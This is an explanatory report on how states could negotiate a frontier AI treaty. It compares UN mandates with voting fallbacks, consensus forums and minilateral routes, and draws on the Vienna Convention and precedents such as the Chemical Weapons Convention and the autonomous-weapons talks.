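# Decision rules and mandates for negotiating a frontier AI agreement

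## How a treaty is made and where a state can stop it

A frontier AI agreement would be a treaty in which states accept common rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some authors have proposed strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development, and others a worldwide moratorium on particular systems. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) found that most proposals for new international AI institutions skip the detailed questions of treaty design. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. On frontier AI, states had produced declarations and proposals by December 2026, and the United States and China had a dialogue, but there was no sign of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

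States that want a frontier AI treaty have to settle who negotiates it, under what mandate, and how much agreement is needed to adopt its text. Those choices determine whether one reluctant government can block the treaty for all the others or only decline to join. Much of the background law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Many of its rules apply only where the states concerned have not agreed otherwise.

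### The mandate and the rules of procedure

Negotiations start from a mandate, a decision that names the subject and aim of the talks and often the participants, deadline and rules. The General Assembly gave the mandate for the Vienna Convention on 5 December 1966, when it decided to convene a conference on the law of treaties (United Nations, 2008). It asked for sessions in early 1968 and early 1969 and told the conference to put its results into a convention.

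Whether one state can block a mandate at this stage depends on where the others seek it. In the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, an unwilling state can be outvoted. On 25 November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft concerns the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI and does not start treaty talks. A mandate for treaty talks could also pass over objections, although the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for questions that count as important.

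The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN system's standing forum for arms control treaties, decides by consensus, so one member's objection is enough to block a decision. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, reports that the Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years because its members cannot agree on what to negotiate. It adds that when one delegation is willing to object, several other governments that also object can stay silent, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is.

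Reluctant states can also allow a mandate once it is weak enough. In November 2026, UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The participants did not commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General and many governments wanted, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). That dispute will presumably resume at the next session.

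Once a conference meets, it adopts its rules of procedure. By default, under Article 9(2) of the Vienna Convention, it adopts the text of a treaty by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. A single state therefore cannot impose a consensus rule or block one.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained the same-majority requirement in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). The Commission feared that without a fixed starting point, a conference could get stuck arguing about how to choose its voting rule. Some members would have let a simple majority choose. Others objected that 51 states out of 100 could then decide to adopt the treaty itself by 51 votes, overriding a large minority. The Commission settled on two-thirds for both decisions.

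The Commission's draft required the support of two-thirds of the states participating in the conference, but the final treaty requires only two-thirds of those present and voting. If 150 states take part and 30 abstain, the draft rule would have required 100 votes in favour, while the final rule requires 80, because the UN usually treats abstaining states as not voting. Of the states that voted on the AI resolution of November 2026, 58 per cent supported it. That was enough for a committee resolution but 12 votes short of the two-thirds a treaty conference would need.

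When states draw up a treaty outside an international conference, the default rule in Article 9(1) requires all of them to consent. The International Law Commission had in mind treaties between two or a few states. But the Vienna Convention does not define an "international conference", so a group of ten or fifteen AI powers would be wise to write down its decision rule. When an international organisation adopts a treaty through one of its own organs, Article 5 preserves that organisation's voting rules.

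### Drafting, consensus and adoption

An unwilling state's bargaining power during drafting depends on whether it could block the text at the end. If adoption requires two-thirds, the state and its allies need more than a third of the votes to block the text, or the others can write it over their objections. If adoption requires consensus, the state can hold out alone, and every other delegation knows this from the start. Drafters who get stuck can postpone the dispute. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's trade law commission, describes in a note on its working methods how it once put disputed provisions of a draft convention in square brackets and left them for a later conference to settle.

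Consensus means a body adopts a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects. A state that dislikes the text can record its reservations and still let the decision pass. In UN usage, unanimity means either a vote with nobody against or complete agreement on the substance, and consensus requires neither.

UNCITRAL's note also collects opinions from the UN's lawyers, who say that most UN bodies use consensus only by habit. Any member can break it by objecting or asking for a vote, and the body must then hold a vote, which the objector may well lose. An objection blocks a decision only in the few bodies whose rules require consensus. The note reports the view that consensus is perhaps best as the preferred method, because where it is the only method, any one participant can "hold the others to ransom". Rules with a voting fallback formalize this preference by having participants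 try for consensus first and vote, usually by two-thirds, if they fail.

Adoption only fixes the wording of the treaty. The International Law Commission explained that a state that votes for a text has not agreed to be bound by it, and must do so through a separate act, such as ratification. A state that joins a consensus is not bound either, and Ebo and Prizeman note that it may let the text pass and then never become a party.

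The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows how the forum can determine whether a few states can block a text at this stage. The negotiating conference worked by consensus, and in March 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria formally objected to the final text. Some delegations argued that the text had enough support to count as consensus despite the objections, but the conference president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The objectors could not block adoption there, but the vote placed no obligation on them.

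### From an adopted text to an obligation

A treaty can open for signature months after it is adopted. The General Assembly adopted a convention on cargo documents on 15 December 2025, but according to the United Nations treaty collection, the convention would not open for signature until the second half of 2026.

A signature makes a treaty binding immediately if the treaty provides for it. More often, the state signs subject to ratification. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention then obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission had wanted this duty to begin when a state agreed to negotiate, but Article 18 contains no such clause. A government could therefore negotiate a limit on the computing power used to train AI models while letting its companies start ever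 larger training runs, without breaching Article 18.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same legal effect. A state that does not want to be bound need not do anything, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither rights nor obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 requires an outsider to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind outsiders as customary international law, once states in general follow it and accept it as law. That usually takes years, which makes it poorly suited to rules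 about a technology that changes from month to month.

A state can also join a treaty without accepting all of it. When it ratifies or accedes, it may enter a reservation, a declaration that certain provisions will not apply to it or will apply differently. The treaty can forbid reservations, and no reservation may contradict the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every party must accept a reservation if only a limited number of states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole of it. A frontier AI treaty among a few powers would probably fall under that rule, so any one of them could block another's reservation.

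A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have consented to it. The treaty normally sets the threshold for this itself, and that threshold can restore a veto to states that lost it at the adoption stage. If the treaty sets no threshold, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that it enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound.

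States can also refuse to accept amendments to a treaty they have joined. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party that rejects an amendment remains bound only by the old version, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Villalobos and Maas discuss the framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and later add the details through protocols. A party to the framework can usually decline a protocol, so a government that accepted broad principles on AI safety might never accept numerical limits.

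### Blocking, staying outside and defeating the purpose

A holdout is a state that refuses to agree to a text or to join a treaty. The word "veto" is used loosely for three different things a holdout can do in this process.

- A state *blocks* when it prevents the adoption of a text, or the entry into force of a treaty, for everyone. It can do so only because some rule lets it, and a different rule would take the power away.
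- A state *stays outside* when it declines to join a treaty that others bring into force without it. Article 34 protects this freedom for all states, and the decision rule at the conference has no effect on it.
- A state *defeats the purpose* of a treaty when it stays outside and the treaty, though in force, can no longer achieve what its parties wanted. This power comes from what the state controls, such as chip factories or AI companies. No conference can vote it away. A state in this position is a key state.

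Suppose 120 states meet to write a Training Limits Treaty. Each party would stop its companies from using more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model until international inspectors had examined the developer's safety tests. Each would also register every large shipment of AI chips leaving its territory. The text satisfies 117 of the states. The other three are a small state with no large data centres, a state whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a leading AI power whose companies train the most capable models.

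If the conference decides by consensus, any one of the three holdouts can block the treaty. Even the small state can do it by objecting on the last afternoon, perhaps over a quarrel that has nothing to do with AI. If the conference can vote by two-thirds, the three together cannot stop the text, which passes by 117 votes to 3.

The differences begin after the vote. If the small state stays outside the treaty, the parties lose little by going ahead. The limits still apply to every company that trains large models, and the inspectors still see all the data centres that matter. That could change if a developer moved its computers there to escape the treaty, so the parties would have some reason to monitor the state.

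If the chip-making state stays outside the treaty, chips leave its factories unrecorded, and the parties cannot tell how much computing power is building up in other countries that have not joined. As a partial remedy, the parties could record chips arriving at their own borders, or refuse to sell the chip-making state the machines and materials its factories need. The treaty would still restrain the parties' own companies, but the parties would know much less about companies elsewhere. Whether that defeats the treaty's purpose depends on how easily other suppliers could replace the chip-making state and on what the parties wanted the register for.

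If the leading AI power does not join, the treaty enters into force with a secretariat and inspectors but does not cover the world's most capable models, and it may restrain only its parties. A rival AI power that voted for the text may well decide not to ratify, since it would be holding back its own companies while the leading power's carried on. For the treaty's purpose, this outcome is about as bad as a failed conference, and the leading power needed no veto to cause it.

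A voting rule would therefore have taken away all of the small state's power, while the leading AI state would have lost a formal veto but kept most of its influence.

### The four routes

States that want a frontier AI treaty have four broad routes. They can seek a UN mandate for a conference that aims for consensus but votes if necessary, or take the subject to a forum that adopts nothing without consensus. The leading AI powers could also begin by themselves and let others join later (a minilateral start), in which case Article 9(1) would require each of them to consent to the text. Finally, willing states could write a treaty and open it to the rest. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines did this in Oslo in 1997, outside the UN, and Ebo and Prizeman record that the rules allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus proved impossible. The table assumes that willing states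 would choose the same rule for AI.

| Route | Who negotiates | Who can block the text | Who can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mandate with a vote as the fallback | All UN members that choose to attend | No single state; only a group with more than a third of the votes cast | Any state, including one that lost the vote |
| Forum that decides by consensus | The members of the forum | Any one member | Any state, including a member that let the text pass |
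| Start among the leading AI powers | The few powers that agree to talk | Each of them | All other states, until they choose to accede; also any of the powers, though the rest may then see little point in going on |
| Treaty among willing states, then open to all | States that share the aim and come to the talks | Participants with more than a third of the votes cast; states that stayed away have no vote | Any state, including a leading AI power |

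## The case for a UN mandate with a vote as the fallback

A UN mandate would come from the General Assembly. Supporters favor this route because no member has a veto there, so no single government could stop talks from starting. Delegates would then try to agree on a text by consensus and vote only if that failed. The Assembly has previously opened negotiations on cybercrime and tax over the objections of powerful states. On AI, it has created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign of a resolution proposing treaty talks on frontier AI.

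### How the Assembly starts a negotiation

A government that wants treaty talks drafts a resolution and looks for co-sponsors. One of the Assembly's main committees, on which every member sits, normally considers the draft first and decides by simple majority. The full Assembly then makes its own decision.

Article 18 of the UN Charter sets the majorities for that second decision. "Important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Charter's list includes recommendations on international peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. Other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can also add categories to the list by a simple majority.

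Opponents of a proposal can use this last power against it. In 1961 a majority of the Assembly classed China's representation at the UN as an important question. In 1970, 51 states voted to seat the government in Beijing and 49 voted against, but the proposal failed because it needed a two-thirds majority.

Sponsors of a frontier AI mandate would therefore have to consider how they describe AI. If they present it as a danger to international peace, they invite the argument that the mandate needs a two-thirds majority. A simple majority would probably be enough if they present it as a matter of economic development, but many delegations would then expect the talks to cover funding and access to technology.

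The General Assembly resolution that creates a negotiating committee or calls a conference should also settle the subject, sessions, deadline and decision rule. The Assembly left the decision rule for later when it set up negotiations on the UN convention against cybercrime. It approved the negotiations, which Russia had proposed, in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, over the opposition of the United States and the European Union. It did not set the committee's decision rule until May 2021, partly because of the pandemic. The rule let the committee adopt substantive decisions by two-thirds of those present and voting, but only after the chair, acting on a decision by the committee's officers, had told delegates that every effort to reach consensus had been exhausted.

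Somebody has to judge when that point has come, and a chair who can decide alone can call a vote early. The rules of the UN conference on the law of the sea, which opened in 1973, made this harder. Any 15 delegations could have a first vote on a matter of substance put off for up to ten days. The conference also had to decide that it had exhausted all efforts at agreement, by the same large majority it needed for the substance.

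Under a two-thirds rule, a text passes if at least twice as many states vote for it as against it. The AI governance draft of November 2026 fell short of that ratio, but would have reached it if all 47 abstaining states had voted in favour. Uncommitted states would probably also decide a close vote on a frontier AI treaty, and both sides would spend much of the negotiation trying to win them over.

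Under a UN mandate, either a conference can adopt the treaty under its own rules, or a committee can send a finished text to the General Assembly, which adopts it by resolution. In the Assembly, Article 18 applies again, so a simple majority may be enough if the text does not concern an "important question". Sponsors who want two-thirds support for the final text would do better to write that requirement into the mandate.

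### What supporters hope to gain

The clearest advantage is that no government can stop the talks alone. When the Assembly voted in early 2026 on the members of its AI panel, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Under a two-thirds rule, those two would have needed 57 more states to vote with them to block the decision.

Supporters also expect the possibility of a vote to make delegates compromise before one takes place. A delegation that knows it can lose has a reason to trade its objections for changes to the text, and the majority has a reason to offer them, since a treaty adopted by a bare two-thirds may attract few parties. The cybercrime talks fit this account fairly well. The United States and the EU states had voted against holding them but took part and bargained over the text. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran forced votes on deleting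 several provisions, including human rights safeguards, and lost. The committee then approved the whole convention without a vote, and so did the Assembly that December. The opponents may have had other reasons to bargain, so this does not prove that the voting rule produced the compromise.

The Assembly's work on tax is a second case, though it ended less well for supporters. In 2023 its economic committee voted by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, for a text headed "Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations", according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*. The text set up a committee to draft terms of reference for a tax convention. A year later the economic committee approved the follow-up by 125 to 9, with 46 abstentions, according to the UN's *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*.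 Opposition fell because the EU members moved from voting against to abstaining. Losing the first vote seems to have made them more willing to work with the process. The United States remained opposed, and in February 2025 its delegation walked out of the committee's opening session.

A third argument is that most states have no company that trains frontier models and would have no seat in talks among the leading AI powers. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article from a German political foundation, argues that AI is too consequential "to be left in the hands of a few". It also reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on societies that had not consented to it. Interest among governments has grown quickly. At the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations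 four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from a research centre at New York University.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the UN's greater legitimacy, compared with the G7, the OECD and the AI summits, to its universal membership and the formally equal terms on which countries meet there. It also says that states find it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator when everybody has to agree. A voting fallback is meant to reduce that problem by letting the majority keep a provision that a few states refuse to accept. Those states may then stay outside the agreement, so a stronger text can mean fewer parties.

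### Singapore's suggestion

Of all governments, Singapore has come closest to proposing this route. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states should consider every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compares the idea to the UN's climate convention. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly called for a common international legal framework.

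Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He instead wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an international institution that could set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. He argued that any durable approach must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models.

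As Garekar reports the speech, Balakrishnan did not name a negotiating body, a deadline or a decision rule. The words "UN Framework Convention" suggest negotiations in the General Assembly, but they could also describe a text that a smaller group drafts and later brings to the UN. He also did not say whether talks should go ahead if the United States or China refused to take part. Singapore would have to settle that question before it could draft a resolution, because it determines whether a voting fallback is worth the dispute it would cause. Balakrishnan called for the idea to be explored but did not request a mandate, and there is no sign yet that Singapore has submitted a request.

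### How the Assembly has decided on AI so far

In September 2024, as part of a set of commitments called the Global Digital Compact, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The details are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so no member, including the United States, insisted on one.

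The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they can describe a risk from frontier models but are not supposed to tell governments what to do about it.

The Dialogue is a platform for governments and others "to discuss international cooperation" and share best practices. It meets once a year for up to two days, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI systems, human oversight, human rights, open-source software and the gaps in capacity between rich and poor countries. It excludes military uses. It has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, set binding rules or supervise companies. Before the first session, UN officials stressed that the Dialogue should complement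 other initiatives and not centralise governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

That session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

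At that review the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. It would be a natural time to propose treaty talks, though the sponsors would need a new resolution, which they could introduce at any session. They will have agreed language to build on if the common understandings include limits on frontier models, but would have to draft a mandate almost from scratch if the co-chairs report only general phrases about cooperation.

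The agreement broke down over the panel's membership less than six months after resolution 79/325. The Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Newsday. China, Russia and most US allies voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the list. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" by the UN and criticised how it chose the members. The panel still went ahead, with two Americans on it. About 70 members had no recorded vote or abstention, so the result is weaker evidence of worldwide enthusiasm than the margin suggests.

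The vote shows that the Assembly can outvote the United States on AI, at least when it needs little American cooperation. A panel can write reports without that cooperation, but inspectors under a frontier AI treaty would need it to enter an American data centre.

The draft resolution of November 2026 divided states along different lines. Russia introduced it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft sought to influence the review of UN digital policy before substantive discussions had begun, according to EconoTimes. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the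 existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

Several governments that want stronger rules for AI therefore voted against a UN text on AI governance, because of who had written it and how it treated an existing process. Supporters of a frontier AI mandate cannot assume that the 117 states of the panel vote would back them. The sponsors' identity may matter nearly as much as the text. (The Assembly's disarmament committee has also voted on autonomous weapons, which have their own forum in Geneva.)

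### Objections from Washington, and what China wants

The US government rejects any UN governance of AI. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the meeting that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He also argued that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua.

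US officials have taken this position more than once. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In June 2026, a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, rejected a global framework and proposed partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Lovelace had made much the same offer to "like-minded nations" after the panel vote, and said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

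Supporters have a good legal answer to the fear of lost authority. Neither a negotiating mandate nor the adoption of a treaty would put any American company under UN control, because the United States would be bound only if it chose to join. It could send delegates, argue for a narrow text and still refuse to ratify. It could also join later under a different government, though whether outvoted states actually do so is a separate question. But this legal answer does little to help the treaty achieve its purpose, because a treaty without the United States could leave many of the most capable models uncovered. The walkout from the tax talks suggests that the United States does not always think it worthwhile to stay and negotiate.

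China's position is friendlier to the UN, though how much it would accept is unclear. At the September meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which could mean anything from a discussion forum to inspections of Chinese laboratories. In 2025 a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), though by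 consensus he may have meant only broad agreement. None of these statements commits China to a treaty that a majority could adopt over its objection.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the Security Council meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN framework. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue between governments to rest on consensus. Yet two months later Russia put its own draft resolution to the General Assembly, where the vote was divided. Governments tend to favour consensus when they expect to be in the minority, so a sponsor of AI talks should probably discount their statements of principle about decision rules. The Security Council can bind states without their consent, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto.

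### The pace of UN work

A second objection is that AI moves faster than UN diplomacy. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that many UN processes date from "an era of telegrams" and cannot keep up. The Assembly's record on AI partly supports this. UN members agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024 but did not settle the terms until August 2025, after what CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes as several months of negotiations. The panel's members began their terms in February 2026. The second Dialogue will meet more than two and a half years after the original agreement, and its co-chairs will still be looking for common understandings.

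The cybercrime convention took five years from mandate to adoption, but treaty talks can go faster. The General Assembly created the committee for the climate convention in December 1990, and delegates adopted the text in May 1992, about 17 months later. If the Assembly approved a frontier AI mandate at the end of 2027, talks would produce a text in the spring of 2029 at the climate convention's pace, or at the end of 2032 at the cybercrime convention's. States would still have to ratify it after that.

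The climate talks were quick partly because the delegates left the hardest matter, binding national limits on emissions, out of the convention. Those limits came with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which entered into force in 2005. A framework convention on AI could likewise bring early agreement on principles and a long wait for limits on training or deployment. This objection applies to Singapore's suggestion, although early institutions could still be useful if they started testing models before states had agreed on the limits.

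Voting can shorten the end of a negotiation when one or two delegations are holding up a text that the rest accept. It does much less to speed up the earlier work of defining a frontier model, deciding what inspectors may see and protecting commercial secrets. A small group would face the same technical work, with fewer delegations to satisfy.

### Majorities without frontier developers

Perhaps the most awkward objection to a vote is that the Assembly could reach two-thirds without any state whose companies train frontier models. Most of the states voting for strict limits would have no frontier training to restrict, so their votes would be little evidence of whether the limits were workable. The same majority might also have other priorities. The co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue repeatedly mentions unequal access to AI, computing power, skills and infrastructure, according to CADE's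 *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the November debate, Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

Supporters can reply that states without frontier developers still bear the risks, so the AI powers should not write the rules alone. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that no country can contain the dangers of frontier AI by itself. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at the borders of the countries that built the model.

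The demand for access to AI could also help the negotiation. AI powers that want wide acceptance of safety rules could offer computing power or training for officials in exchange to governments that want them. A mandate that covered both safety and access would make such trades easier, but it would also add points of disagreement, and talks on a narrow safety treaty could turn into talks about development finance.

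Some of what AI companies have asked for would depend less on a majority vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to the Council "narrow agreements that all countries can support", such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Delegates could plausibly agree on such a ban by consensus, and the option of a vote would mainly stop one government from holding it up over an unrelated issue. Amodei also asked for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. To set up those systems, a majority in New York would need the cooperation of the few governments that have such models on their territory.

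## The case for a forum that decides by consensus

Supporters of consensus argue that governments hosting frontier AI companies should have a veto over a treaty's text, since they can refuse to cooperate with the treaty either way. A veto makes it safer for these governments to attend, and any text they do not block has at least their acquiescence. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which about 40 states negotiated by consensus and which led to the destruction of every declared stockpile. The closest AI case is a set of talks on autonomous weapons, where in November 2026 consensus produced a weaker mandate than most participants wanted.

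### What a veto does for powerful states

In 1978 the General Assembly's special session on disarmament called for a single negotiating forum "of limited size taking decisions on the basis of consensus", which led to the Conference on Disarmament. Ebo and Prizeman explain that many states believed only consensus would produce security agreements that governments found credible and would carry out.

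A veto also lets a delegation make offers earlier in the talks. Suppose a leading AI power is willing to let inspectors see its companies' safety tests but not their models. Under a voting rule, it might withhold the offer because a majority could accept it and then vote for access to the models too. If it can block the final text, it can offer the tests early and still refuse if others demand the models.

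According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, many major military powers want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in a consensus forum because of this protection. The paper suggests that the United States and Russia might be more open to a new UN process on military AI if every outcome required consensus. In June 2026 the United States stayed away from informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, which the General Assembly had set up despite US opposition. Russia had also voted against the exchanges but attended, and said there that any further dialogue must rest on consensus and include all the major powers.

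However, a consensus rule does not always persuade the United States to take part. Earlier in 2026 it opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus. The Commission could then meet only informally. The United States preferred not to have the discussion, even though it could have blocked any recommendation it disliked.

A UN working group on the security of information technology is a more encouraging example. The General Assembly told the group to act by consensus, and the group adopted three progress reports and a final report between 2021 and 2025. Ebo and Prizeman describe how governments let these reports through by issuing statements of dissent. In 2023 Russia, China and nine other states reserved the right to reject passages on human rights and humanitarian law. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from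 paragraphs that mentioned gender or the UN's development goals, but it did not block the report. Russia, China and the United States therefore all stayed in one process for years. But they were agreeing to reports, and a government can accept an unwelcome sentence more easily in a report than in a treaty.

For frontier AI, the most important argument for consensus is probably that limits on a capability need the consent of the states that have it. Ebo and Prizeman think that some humanitarian norms of warfare could plausibly gain broad support under more flexible rules, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. A limit on training frontier models is closer to the nuclear case, since inspectors could do little without the host government's help.

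This is a good argument for obtaining the consent of the few states that host frontier developers. It does not justify giving a veto to every other participant, including governments with no AI industry. Supporters can reply that giving everyone a veto avoids listing the governments whose consent is required, and that the UN members left off such a list would be unlikely to approve it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

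The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have and accept inspections. The Conference on Disarmament worked on it for twelve years, starting in 1980 with a committee that was allowed only to define the issues. In 1984 the members allowed the committee to negotiate everything except the final drafting. In 1991 they told it to aim for agreement by 1992, and it met that target.

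The consensus rule gave doubtful members bargaining power. Several developing countries, for example, objected to Western export controls on chemicals. In August 1992 Australia, speaking for a group of supplier countries, promised that they would review them for states that complied with the convention. The Conference approved the text the following month. When the convention opened for signature in January 1993, 130 states signed within three days. It now has more than 190 parties, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the parties' declared stockpiles.

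The decision rule explains only part of this success. The Conference had the same rule throughout the 1980s and did not finish the text. Around 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, which held more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that parties later declared, changed their positions. In June 1990 they signed a bilateral agreement to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s had also made other governments keener on a ban. A conference that could vote would probably have adopted a similar text by then, though perhaps with fewer concessions to developing countries and fewer early signatures.

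The Conference negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty under the same consensus rule a few years later, but this time the rule failed. India blocked consensus on the text in 1996, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it with India voting against it.

Membership also mattered. Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Syria joined the Conference on Disarmament only in 1996, so none of them could block the chemical weapons text in 1992. Egypt, which was a member, let the text pass but has never joined the convention. Consensus worked in a group of limited size that included both main possessors of chemical weapons and happened to leave out some likely objectors. Frontier AI talks open to all UN members would not leave out likely objectors in this way.

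States negotiated the convention by consensus, but its members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if they still disagree after 24 hours. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to have the convention's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. An AI power might likewise accept majority decisions under a treaty if it could have blocked the treaty itself during negotiations.

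### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework convention, to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used. They adopted their latest protocol in 2003. By then, supporters of a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines had given up on the CCW and negotiated their treaty outside it.

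The CCW's parties created an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016 and have slowly widened its task. In 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a 2022 CCW document. In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a 2025 CCW document.

The group was due to finish those elements on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that day that diplomats were unsure it would. It did adopt a report, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the report, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible.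 Responsibility for the weapon's use cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support, but the report does not include one.

### The October draft and the count of supporters

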